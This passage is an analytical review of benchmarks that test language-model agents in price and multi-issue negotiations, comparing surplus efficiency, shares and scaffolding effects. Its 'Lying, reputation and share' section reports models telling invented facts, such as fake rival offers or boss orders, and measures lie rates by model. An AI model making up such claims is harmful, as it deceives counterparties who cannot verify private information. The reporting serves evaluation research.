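- The critical violation rate is the fraction of all negotiations in which the agent breaks a basic rule, by offering or accepting a price beyond its own limit, leaving the allowed price range or making an invalid move.

Readers can misjudge a game from its transcript, so the formulas matter. Zhang and colleagues give an example of weak selling in which GPT-5.4 gradually lowered its asking price from 55 and accepted the program's offer of 29.72. They put its share of the surplus at about zero. But the program's maximum price was 29.7 and GPT-5.4's minimum was 17.8, so by their formula GPT-5.4 took the entire surplus.

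### Nearly every model closes the deal

The table shows results for the negotiations in which a deal was possible. The last column, the agreement rate minus surplus efficiency, is the average share left for the program. With each offer, the fixed scripts at the bottom concede a set percentage of the remaining distance to their own limit.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Surplus efficiency | Surplus given agreement | Belief error | Program's share |
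|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 | 0.699 | 0.222 | 0.30 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 | 0.721 | 0.218 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.660 | 0.672 | 0.229 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 0.640 | 0.641 | 0.260 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.639 | 0.641 | 0.271 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.228 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 | 0.611 | 0.228 | 0.39 |
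| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 0.604 | 0.614 | 0.237 | 0.38 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.212 | 0.39 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 97.1% | 0.597 | 0.614 | 0.236 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.531 | 0.535 | 0.242 | 0.46 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 | 0.523 | 0.247 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 | 0.363 | 0.251 | 0.33 |
| Fixed script, 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 | n/a | 0.61 |
| Fixed script, 10% | 94.5% | 0.290 | 0.307 | n/a | 0.66 |
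| Fixed script, 1% | 92.2% | 0.273 | 0.296 | n/a | 0.65 |

Apart from GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, every model closed at least 95.1% of the possible deals. The paper's text gives the lowest rate as 93.4%, which doesn't match its results table. The agreement rate therefore no longer separates current models, and a simple script closes deals as often as the best of them. Among models that closed at least 97%, surplus efficiency ranged from 0.522 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest agreement rate of all.

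Much of the difference seems to come from how long each model keeps bargaining. When selling and making the first offer, Doubao finished in 2.1 rounds on average, compared with 4.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.0 for GLM-5.1. Twelve of the 13 models also got a larger share of the gains from closed deals as sellers than as buyers. AgenticPay also found a seller advantage, but with models playing both sides. In TERMS-Bench, the opposing program follows mirrored rules as buyer and seller, so a weak opposing buyer cannot explain the advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed price range may favor sellers, or that models may have learned that sellers ask high prices.

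The ranking stays fairly similar with other prices. For 11 of the models, Zhang and colleagues replaced the invented prices with ones based on Amazon listings, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The ranking changes more in hard negotiations, where the zone is narrow and the program concedes little. In the hardest fifth of negotiations, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first place to fifth, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.51.

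### Walking away, and reading the other side

When the two sides' limits left no room for a deal, only one of the 13 models, Qwen3.6-Plus, made one, and it did so once. Much of this apparent restraint is due to the program the models bargained against, which never accepts a price beyond its own limit and, after the early rounds, may walk out if the model's offers stay beyond that limit. Claude Opus 4.6 itself ended only 6% of these negotiations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. GPT-4o-mini ended all of them, but it also rejected many deals that would have benefited it, so it was probably not detecting that a deal was impossible.

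Qwen3.6-Plus also offered or accepted a price beyond its own limit in about 6% of the negotiations with no zone of possible agreement, and Grok 4.20 did so in 4.5%. A more flexible opponent might have turned more of these mistakes into losing deals.

The models were poor at judging the program's stance. Always giving each of the three stances a probability of one third would produce an error of 0.333 on that part of the belief score. Only three of the ten models with a separately reported stance error did better, and the best scored 0.324.

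All 13 models still earned less when the program's messages reflected its stance than when the same program kept a neutral tone. Their surplus efficiency fell by between 0.009 (GPT-5.4) and 0.072 (GPT-5.5). Zhang and colleagues also removed the messages for three models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 then took 0.04 more of the surplus in closed deals, while GPT-4o-mini's smaller gain could be chance. This is modest evidence that capable models are still susceptible to friendliness and pressure, although the program did not choose its words to exploit them.

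### Telling the agent what it could not see

A model might earn too little because it misjudges its opponent or because it makes poor use of a correct judgment. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues reran the negotiations with extra information. In one version, the model received the correct probabilities for the program's type, calculated from the moves so far. In another, it learned the true type, including the reservation value. They compared both with a reference strategy computed from the program's rules. The table divides the gap between each model's normal earnings and the reference into three parts:

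| Model | Closed by correct probabilities | Closed by also learning the true type | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |

GPT-4o-mini could not use the information. The stronger models gained little from better probabilities but a lot from certainty, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as difficulty with deciding under uncertainty. That reading is only partly convincing, because a seller who knows the buyer's limit can ask for a price just below it, so some of the gain comes from information that no amount of skill would reveal. The reference strategy works from probabilities, which helps explain how Claude Opus 4.7 could beat it after learning the truth.

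A second experiment revealed the information in steps to GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini. These are the surplus efficiencies without messages from the program:

| What the model knew | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.558 | 0.201 |
| The program's formulas | 0.610 | 0.165 |
| Also which of the six versions it faced | 0.608 | 0.141 |
| Also its urgency and stance | 0.636 | 0.145 |
| Also its reservation value | 0.967 | 0.182 |

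With full information, GPT-4o-mini stated the program's type almost perfectly (a belief error of 0.006) but still earned less than a fifth of the surplus, so it failed to use that knowledge well in its offers. It was the only small model tested, but it is also older than the others and lacks their step-by-step reasoning, so its size may not explain the result.

Better instructions also helped GPT-5. An automatic method for rewriting prompts raised its score from 0.674 to 0.776. In this test, the score also gave credit for correct exits. The improved agent closed fewer deals but earned more from the ones it closed.

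### Profits and bankruptcies

Zhang and colleagues also measure bargaining skill in money. In the commerce version, the agent buys goods from a supplier and resells them. Over 192 negotiations, Claude Opus 4.6 made $68,592, the best fixed script made $48,776 and GPT-4o-mini made $19,786. Claude missed 29% of the available profit, while GPT-4o-mini missed 80%. GPT-4o-mini walked away from two thirds of its negotiations and lost money on a third of the deals it closed.

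The bankroll version links 50 purchases into one session. According to Zhang and colleagues' project website, each session starts with $100 and ends early if the balance falls below zero. Each purchase costs the agent $8 in overhead plus $1 per round of talks. Five models completed all four of their sessions without going bankrupt, with average final balances between $380 (GPT-5.5) and $443 (GLM-5.1). These averages are too close to rank the models with so few sessions. Grok 4.20 averaged $110 and went bankrupt once, while GPT-4o-mini averaged $21 and went bankrupt twice.

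Grok's result is surprising because its surplus efficiency in the main test was almost equal to GPT-5.5's. Overhead explains part of the difference. If both paid around $11 in overhead per purchase, GPT-5.5 earned roughly $17 per purchase before overhead and Grok $11. Grok's gross profit was only about a third lower, but after overhead GPT-5.5 made about $6 per purchase and Grok roughly broke even. It is unclear why the gross profits differed that much, and with four sessions per model, luck could account for much of the gap.

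### Language models against specialized programs

The fixed scripts in TERMS-Bench are deliberately crude. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, a freight tournament from November 2026, used much stronger programs and added competition. Shippers negotiate with several carriers at once, and carriers with several shippers. A matching procedure then pairs them, with shippers preferring the lowest agreed rate and carriers the highest. An agent can therefore agree on a good price and still lose the customer to a rival.

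Nine programs competed on both sides of the market. Two followed written rules, one searched over possible offers, two calculated the offer with the best expected result, two imitated one of the calculating programs, and two learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Some rounds included all nine on each side, while others had only seven shippers or seven carriers, with a different pair left out each time.

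Among carriers in the balanced market, four programs tied for the lead, with average margins of $80 to $99 above the route's reference price: ML2 (an imitator), RL (trained by reinforcement learning without rivals), and OPT2 and OPT (the two calculating programs). The simplest rule-based program, R, came last at −$46. Among shippers, eight of the nine programs had similar results.

When there were too few shippers, RL's success rate in finding a customer fell from 62% to 16%. It still earned around $255 on each load it won, but most shippers went to cheaper carriers. This is an important limitation of any benchmark with a single captive counterpart, including TERMS-Bench, because a model that holds out for a large share looks excellent when the other side cannot go elsewhere.

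The researchers then tested nine open language models in a smaller market without scarcity. Each model spent 40 simulated days in each role, competing with R, OPT2 and ML2 for the same customers or carriers:

| Agent | Matched as carrier | Average margin | Matched as shipper | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 | 100% | $69 | 99% | $1,118 |
| OPT2 | 100% | $64 | 100% | $1,149 |
| R | 100% | −$61 | 100% | $1,163 |
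| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | −$18 | 50% | $3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80% | −$64 | 97% | $463 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 90% | −$65 | 95% | $380 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | −$113 | 100% | $549 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | −$136 | 60% | $407 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 97% | −$88 | 100% | $585 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | $25 | 97% | $1,264 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | −$21 | 100% | $909 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 3% | $0 | 3% | $4 |

Against OPT2 and ML2, the language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons by a statistically significant margin, and the other four were inconclusive. Against R, they lost ten, won four and drew four. Two of those wins were by Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek-R1 70B, which usually failed to find a customer. A day without a customer counts as zero, which is better than R's average result, a loss.

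Llama 3.3 70B had the highest profit of any shipper, but its lead could be due to chance. The larger Llama and Qwen models did better than smaller ones from the same family in most comparisons. DeepSeek-R1 70B failed because it took about 92 seconds to answer on the researchers' single workstation, and the limit was 90.

These results are weak evidence about current frontier models. All nine models are old by the standards of late 2026, and each had only one prompt. The researchers work for a freight-technology company and designed the rival programs for this market. In TERMS-Bench, the 12 newer models all beat the fixed scripts easily, but neither study tested a frontier model against a program as good as OPT2.

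### What the other side gets

TERMS-Bench does not score the scripted opponent's results, because a script has no welfare. The last column of the table, however, shows what a person in the script's place would have received. Claude Opus 4.6 closed almost twice as many of the possible deals as GPT-4o-mini, yet the script's average share was slightly lower against Opus 4.6, at 30% compared with 33%. Opus 4.6 created a large gain by reaching more agreements, but it took all of that gain and a little more. Opponents of GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 would also have been marginally better off with GPT-4o-mini, even though it let nearly half of the deals fail. Doubao, which did worst for its own principal among the newer models, left the script 48%.

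In the bankroll version, the agent meets each of five scripted suppliers about ten times, but driving a hard bargain in one meeting does not change the supplier's rules in the next. A real supplier might respond by raising its opening price or selling to someone else.

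## Business-school negotiations: PieArena

PieArena tests how much a model takes for itself and, unlike a price-only game against a script, whether it finds better terms for both sides. It uses cases adapted from MBA negotiation courses. Zhu and colleagues at Yale, Rutgers and Berkeley (not the Zhu of the consumer-price study) had models negotiate with copies of themselves, with one another and with trained students. The models that reached the most efficient deals with their own copies were often not the ones that took the largest shares against other models.

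### The cases and the models

PieArena uses six cases:

| Case | Subject | Who negotiated |
|---|---|---|
| SnyderMed | A job offer with several terms | Students with students, models with themselves |
| Hire Talent | A job offer with seven terms | Models with other models, students with GPT-5 |
| IP License | An upfront payment and a bonus for licensing an invention | Models with other models |
| Service Quote | The price of a contractor's job | Models with other models |
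| Main Street | The price of a small property | Students with GPT-5 |
| Site Purchase | A site whose buyer and seller have incompatible demands | Models with themselves, as a screening test |

Each side knows only its own payoffs and outside option. The parties exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds, then each submits the final terms in a fixed format. If the two versions don't match, there is no deal.

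In the job-offer cases, the parties disagree about salary but can trade the start date, location and benefits, which matter more to one side than to the other. In IP License, the firm pays a bonus only if a regulator approves the invention, and the inventor is far more optimistic about approval than the firm. Suppose the firm puts the chance at 10% and the inventor at 60%. A bonus of $1 million then costs the firm $100,000 by its own estimate and is worth $600,000 to the inventor, so replacing part of the upfront payment with a bonus raises the joint surplus. This gain exists only in the parties' expectations, because once the regulator has decided, any bonus paid is a transfer from the firm to the inventor.

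Zhu and colleagues started with 326 chat models available through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models. The 232 that responded reliably each played Site Purchase against themselves six times. In Site Purchase, the buyer's and seller's price limits overlap, but the buyer insists on using the site freely and the seller on preserving its current use, so the right result is no deal. Only 149 models ended all six games without a deal. The next test was SnyderMed, also played six times, and only 20 models always reached a valid deal that beat both sides' outside options. Zhu and colleagues then dropped models that were slow, unstable or nearly identical to others, added some new releases, and ended up with 13.

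The screening shows that most available models could not reliably complete a business-school exercise. It also means that PieArena compares only relatively competent negotiators, which is partly why losing deals were rare in the main tests. Even the worst model, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, avoided them in 95% of its agreements.

### How the ranking model works

In cross-play, each model met each of the 12 others six times in each role, which makes 144 negotiations per model in each case. A simple win-loss table would treat a 51% share and a 95% share as the same result. Zhu and colleagues instead fit a statistical model to the shares themselves. It works as follows:

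1. Every model i has an unknown skill, θᵢ. The skill of Gemini 2.5 Flash is set at zero, and the others are measured relative to it.
2. For a negotiation between model i in the first role and model j in the second, the method calculates η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + γx + φ. Here x is +1 if the first role speaks first and −1 if the second does, γ is the effect of speaking first, and φ is the advantage that the first role has in that case.
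3. The expected share of model i is μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), which always lies between 0 and 1.
4. The actual share varies around μ according to a Beta distribution, a family of probability distributions for numbers between 0 and 1. Its variance is μ(1 − μ) / (1 + κ), so a high κ means that results in that case stay close to the expected share.
5. A computer searches for the skills and other quantities that make all the observed shares most likely.

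In Service Quote, GPT-5 had a skill of 0.460 and Claude Opus 4.5 had −0.318, a gap of 0.778. Before any adjustment for role or speaking order, GPT-5's expected share is therefore 1 / (1 + e^(−0.778)), or 69%. The role effect φ is 0.477 in this case, so GPT-5 should get 78% in the favored role and 57% in the other. Between two equally skilled models, the one in the favored role would get 62% of the surplus, which is about what GPT-5 would get against the sixth-ranked model with no role or speaking-order effects. Speaking first reduced a model's share by about 4 percentage points.

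With these corrections, the method predicted shares in new negotiations more accurately than Elo, the rating system used in chess. Zhu and colleagues found that its predictions missed the actual share by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 17 for Elo. That error is still large, so the ranking describes average results and is a poor guide to any single deal.

The ranking has two limitations. It leaves out failed negotiations because they have no share, so they do not count against a model. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked fourth over all cases although it failed to close about 16% of its negotiations. The ranking also gives more weight to cases with less random variation when combining results. Results varied much more in Hire Talent (κ of about 2.5) than in IP License (κ of about 11.6, where a higher value means less variation), so the combined list for multi-issue games mostly reflects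 IP License. This probably explains why Gemini 3 Pro had the second-highest average share in multi-issue deals but came only seventh on that list. The separate rankings for each case are more informative than the combined ones.

### Good creators and good claimers

The table compares each model's self-play efficiency in SnyderMed with its rank in the three cross-play cases. The models had no extra planning tools, and efficiency is measured only for closed deals.

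| Model | Efficiency in self-play | Rank in Hire Talent | Rank in IP License | Rank in Service Quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 0.943 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.902 | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| *Student pairs* | *0.874* | | | |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
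| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.822 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.814 | 7 | 12 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 0.780 | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The top three models did significantly better than the 23 student pairs, and the bottom six did significantly worse. PieArena has no separate measure of general capability, but newer generations of models usually created more value. Efficiency rose from 0.805 with GPT-4.1 to 0.960 with GPT-5, and from 0.854 with Grok 3 to 0.943 with Grok 4.

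Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models of late 2025, is the clearest exception. It wasted a fifth of the possible surplus, and its deals varied very little, so it seems to have repeatedly settled for similar, mediocre compromises. All models ran on OpenRouter's default reasoning settings, which may have left some without step-by-step reasoning. That could have lowered Claude's results, but reasoning alone was not enough to do well, because o4-mini ran at high reasoning effort and did even worse.

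Only GPT-5 combined the best efficiency with a top-three place in both a multi-issue case and the price case. Claude Opus 4.5 created little value but ranked first and second at claiming it in the two multi-issue cases. GPT-5.2 created a lot of value but came 11th in Hire Talent. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between efficiency and claiming is 0.25 for Hire Talent, 0.05 for IP License and 0.39 for Service Quote. With so few models, correlations below about 0.56 could plausibly be due to chance. Many neighboring ranks are also statistically tied.

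The best available evidence from PieArena therefore suggests that creating and claiming value are at most loosely related. The comparison with Hire Talent is the fairest because both cases are job offers, but the two columns still come from different cases and opponents.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, measured joint efficiency and the division of surplus in the same games and found a clearer pattern than PieArena did. More capable models raised joint efficiency and also took more surplus from weaker ones. The researchers ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in which the agents divided items, bargained over treaties or allocated a public budget. They measured capability by reasoning budget and by a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The link between capability and results may be harder to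 see in PieArena because its pool of models was narrower and pre-screened.

A weaker model loses by facing a stronger one only if its smaller share outweighs any increase in the joint surplus. If GPT-5 kept its efficiency of 0.960 against a weaker model and took 60% of the surplus, the weaker model would get about 38% of the best possible total. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, sharing equally at an efficiency of 0.754, would also get about 38% each. In this example, GPT-5 gets all the extra value and its opponent ends up no worse off. PieArena cannot show how often this happens, because it ranks cross-play by share, not joint surplus.

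### Planning and keeping track of offers

Zhu and colleagues also gave every model a scaffold, meaning extra software that guides it through the task. Before each message, the model writes private notes on past offers and the other side's apparent interests, then writes a plan for the round. The planning instructions are to open ambitiously and to trade issues worth little to the model for ones worth more.

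Six models made significantly more efficient deals in SnyderMed with the scaffold, and none remained significantly worse than the students. The strongest models barely changed. However, several models also closed fewer deals. PieArena's own definition gives a failed negotiation a joint surplus of zero, and including those failures changes the result. The table shows each figure without and then with the scaffold:

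| Model | Efficiency of closed deals | Deals closed out of 20 | Efficiency with failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 → 0.860 | 20 → 12 | 0.75 → 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 → 0.903 | 19 → 20 | 0.76 → 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 → 0.895 | 18 → 16 | 0.72 → 0.72 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.814 → 0.891 | 16 → 16 | 0.65 → 0.71 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842 → 0.934 | 18 → 18 | 0.76 → 0.84 |
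| Grok 3 | 0.854 → 0.962 | 19 → 15 | 0.81 → 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 → 0.948 | 20 → 18 | 0.95 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 → 0.970 | 19 → 19 | 0.91 → 0.92 |

Three of the six models that improved with scaffolding still improve when failed negotiations are counted, and Claude gains the most. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 do worse. Some of these failures may be clerical, because two agents that agree in conversation but submit different terms also have no deal, and a few failures out of 20 can be due to chance. Still, the claim that scaffolding lifts weaker models to human level holds only for negotiations that end in a deal.

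To find out which part of the scaffold helps, Zhu and colleagues tested the notes without the plan on 12 models. The notes alone significantly improved three of them, compared with six for the full scaffold. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from planning, or just from reading an instruction to trade across issues.

Both sides had the scaffold in cross-play, so a model could rise in the ranking only if it benefited more than its rivals. ERNIE 4.5 moved from 12th to 7th in the combined multi-issue ranking, and Grok 3 Mini moved from 11th to 8th. In price bargaining, ERNIE stayed last and fell further behind. GPT-5 led the overall ranking with and without the scaffold.

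The extra notes also seem to have overloaded some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly calculated its own payoff in 80% of multi-issue deals without the scaffold but only 57% with it. GPT-4.1's losing deals rose from about 3% to 10% of its multi-issue agreements. GPT-5.2 made no calculation errors with or without the scaffold.

### GPT-5 against trained students

The human opponents were students at the end of a negotiation course, most of them in business programs. Each had one attempt at a deal. They wrote an analysis of their performance for the course and could win a $200 lottery prize if they reached an agreement.

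In Main Street, the students were always the sellers and GPT-5 the buyer, with $200,000 of surplus to divide. Across 68 deals, GPT-5 took an average of $120,551, or 60.3%. Its share was 58% without the scaffold and 62% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to GPT-5's skill at claiming value. But they never swapped the roles or had students play the case against each other, so they had no comparison to show whether buyers have an advantage. In Service Quote, also a price-only case, the favored role got 62% when the models were equally skilled. If buyers have a similar advantage in Main Street, it could account for most or all of GPT-5's lead.

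Hire Talent is better designed in this respect, because the students played recruiter and candidate equally often. The students had just been coached on multi-issue bargaining, and GPT-5 had the scaffold. Over 40 deals, the students took 53.8% of the surplus to GPT-5's 46.2%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the true average for students could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 63%. A sample this size would probably reveal a medium-sized advantage for either side but could easily miss a small one.

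GPT-5 beat people at haggling and matched them at a complex deal, but the two experiments don't show that the type of negotiation caused the difference. They also differed in roles, coaching and setting (one was in class and the other was homework), among other things. In both, GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, did at least as well as people with a semester of training. Earlier research found that trained students negotiate about as well as professionals.

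### Lying, reputation and share

The models bluffed, as negotiators often do. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 read each transcript and both sides' private instructions and count the lies. A lie was a false statement of fact, such as an invented order from a boss, an invented better outside offer, or a false claim about the rules. Vague remarks such as "budget is tight" did not count.

Over all three cross-play cases, Gemini 3 Pro told 0.40 lies per message, GPT-5.2 told 0.34 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 told 0.32. Grok 4 was much more honest, at 0.11. The rates depended heavily on the kind of negotiation:

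| Model | Lies per message, multi-issue | Lies per message, price only | Average share, multi-issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.48 | 0.24 | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 56% |
| Grok 3 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 50% |
| Grok 4 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 52% |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 0.06 | 0.47 | 37% |
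| Grok 3 Mini | 0.03 | 0.12 | 45% |

Most models lied more when only the price was at stake. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a negotiator who cannot offer a trade has to rely on claims the other side cannot check about costs, deadlines and rival quotes. Gemini 3 Pro, however, lied twice as often in multi-issue cases as in price-only ones. The scaffold had no consistent effect on lying, since Claude Opus 4.5 lied less with it and GPT-4.1 lied more.

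Zhu and colleagues tested whether lying increased a side's share by analyzing 3,270 multi-issue deals that benefited both sides, adjusting for which models took part. If one side told one more lie per message than the other, its share was 3.2 percentage points higher on average. For a typical difference in lying (one standard deviation, or 0.575 lies per message), the gain was 1.9 points, which is small compared with the 12-point effect of role in Service Quote.

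The larger share may also have a cause other than lying. An agent that bargains hard may both lie more and demand more, and the demands alone could explain its larger share. The analysis leaves out failed negotiations, including any that failed because of lies. It also leaves out the price-only case, where most models lied the most.

A second judge, GPT-5.2, scored each negotiator from 0 to 100 on how suitable it seemed for repeat business. A reputation score about 8 points higher, a typical difference, went with a share 1.8 percentage points lower. This link is partly built into the scoring, because the judge had to mark down ultimatums and one-sided demands. No agent met the same partner again with any memory of the first deal, so the study cannot show whether a bad reputation would eventually lose a negotiator more than it gained.

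GPT-5.2 had the best average reputation without the scaffold and the second-highest lie rate. A model could lie often and still earn a good reputation because the reputation judge saw only the conversation and could not detect false claims about a private outside option. A real counterpart could not detect them either. GPT-5.2 also judged its own transcripts, but this probably made little difference. OpenAI judges scored OpenAI models about 1 point higher on the 100-point scale, and removing all scores that judges gave to models from their own company barely changed the rankings.

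The lie counts are less reliable. Zhu and colleagues had eight models judge the transcripts, and on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges' agreement was 0.33 on lies and 0.53 on reputation. They chose GPT-5 as the lie judge because its counts best matched those of two human readers, with a correlation of 0.76 over 96 transcripts. The two readers' counts had a correlation of 0.64 with each other, so GPT-5 was roughly as reliable as a person. The OpenAI judges were also harsher on OpenAI's models, by 0.06 lies per message. Such errors could explain the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 is far too large for that.

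### The Yale study of 15,000 price negotiations

In PieArena, creating value and claiming it are largely separate skills, but a second study from Yale found that in price bargaining the same model could lead in both closing deals and taking surplus. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (December 5, 2026) reported that Yale had highlighted an analysis of bargaining among five leading models. Yale did not name the models or the winner in its announcement, but the analysis is almost certainly from *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), which ran a tournament of exactly this size in April.

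A buyer and a seller negotiate over one item, and neither knows the other's reservation value or whether a bargaining zone exists. Agents make binding offers through a separate command, so a price mentioned in conversation can't be mistaken for an offer. Every model played both roles against every model.

Bergemann and colleagues found that the best model had both the highest share and the highest deal rate, though a tough negotiator might be expected to lose more deals. It opened with a price far above cost, then came down far enough to close the deal.

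They explain this success as price discrimination, or charging each customer close to the most that customer will pay. Suppose a seller has costs of 40 and faces a buyer whose limit may be 50, 70 or 90. If the seller asks for 48 immediately, the buyer accepts whatever its limit, and the seller earns 8. If the seller asks for 85, then 65, then 48, and the buyer takes the first price within its limit, the seller still makes the sale but earns 8, 25 or 45 respectively. The joint surplus is the same either way, but the seller gets much more of it when the buyer's limit is 70 or 90. The method depends on impatient buyers, however, because a buyer that expects the price to fall will wait.

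The most accommodating style did worst for buyers, with both the lowest share and the lowest deal rate. The low deal rate is more surprising than the low share, and possibly arises because a buyer who moves close to its limit early has nothing left to offer when the seller holds out. Weaker models did well only on expensive items, where the bargaining zone was wide enough to leave room for their mistakes, while strong models did about equally well at all prices.

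This is evidence that a strong bargainer can raise the joint surplus, by closing more of the worthwhile deals, and also take more of it. But Bergemann and colleagues let the models use their own strategies instead of assigning them at random. With five models, whatever else the winner did well could also explain its results.

### Choosing a model as a game

If tougher models earn more, principals have a reason to choose them, and that can hurt everyone. Suppose each side can pick an accommodating or a tough model, with these invented payoffs:

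| | Other side picks accommodating | Other side picks tough |
|---|---|---|
| You pick accommodating | 10 for you, 10 for them | 5 for you, 12 for them |
| You pick tough | 12 for you, 5 for them | 6 for you, 6 for them |

The tough model earns you more whether the other side picks the accommodating model (12 instead of 10) or the tough one (6 instead of 5). The other side faces the same choice, so both pick the tough model, and the joint surplus is 12 instead of the 20 they would get if both picked the accommodating one. With different payoffs, both sides might prefer the accommodating model, or each might do best by picking the model the other didn't.

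*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, estimated such a game from actual negotiations. Pairs of agents divided items that the two sides valued differently. The choices were nine versions of language models, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and simple rule-based strategies. The researchers then looked for equilibria, meaning combinations of choices in which neither side could do better by switching. Within those equilibria, they measured how much a principal would lose by choosing a particular model (its regret), the total value both sides received, and whether either side would rather have had the other's items.

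OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit and offered the best balance between total value and fairness. Among the models tested, a principal could therefore get protection from hard bargainers without choosing a model that was bad for the other side. This outcome was better than in the invented example, where self-protection destroys 40% of the surplus.

The Gemini and Claude models of the time were less safe choices, because they had systematic weaknesses against a rigid strategy called Tough. A tournament among cooperative language models could easily have missed these weaknesses. Agents made fewer blatant mistakes when the prompt gave more strategic guidance. The specific recommendation is out of date, because both OpenAI models are old and adding a new model can change which choices are in equilibrium. A principal choosing an agent today would need to rerun the analysis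 with current models and include at least one rigid opponent.

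## Supply contracts compared with a game-theoretic optimum

PieArena compares models with one another and with students. Liang and Xu instead compare them with two perfectly rational negotiators, using a game simple enough that economists can calculate how such negotiators would play. They ran 9,840 negotiations between language models. More capable models wasted less of the surplus and almost never signed losing deals, but whether they took a larger share depended on their role and their opponent.

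### A contract over quantity and payment

A shop buys a product from a seller and resells it for $60 a unit. Each unit costs the seller $30. The two sides must agree on a quantity, q, and a total payment, T, and both get nothing if they fail. Unsold units are worthless. Demand averages 80 units at a high-demand shop and 40 at a low-demand shop, with a standard deviation of 10 at both. The shop knows which kind it is, but the seller knows only that the two kinds are equally likely.

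The expected profits are:

- for the buyer, 60 × expected sales − T;
- for the seller, T − 30q.

Adding the two lines cancels T, so the quantity determines the joint surplus and the payment only divides it. The best order equals average demand, because the last unit then has an even chance of selling and brings in $30 on average, which equals its cost. This order produces a joint surplus of about $2,161 with a high-demand shop and $961 with a low-demand one. An order of 60 units would produce only $1,795 and $595, respectively.

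One agent proposes a contract with a short message, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal, for up to ten rounds. Liang and Xu gave the agents all the formulas and numbers except the shop's demand, which only the buyer's agent saw. They gave the agents no advice on what to offer.

In the main test, each of the nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with itself 240 times. The other negotiations paired different models or changed one feature of the game, such as the retail price.

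### How patience sets the shares

An agent's discount factor measures its patience and reduces its profit with each extra round. A factor of 0.9 cuts profit by 10% per round, and a factor of 0.4 cuts it by 60%.

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, worked out how rational players would divide a fixed sum by alternating offers. Suppose a patient seller (0.9) and an impatient buyer (0.4) divide $100. Let x be what the seller keeps when the seller proposes, and y what the buyer keeps when the buyer proposes. Neither offers more than the other could get by waiting a round, which gives two equations:

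- 100 − x = 0.4y, because waiting to keep y next round is worth 0.4y to the buyer now;
- 100 − y = 0.9x, because waiting to keep x is worth 0.9x to the seller now.

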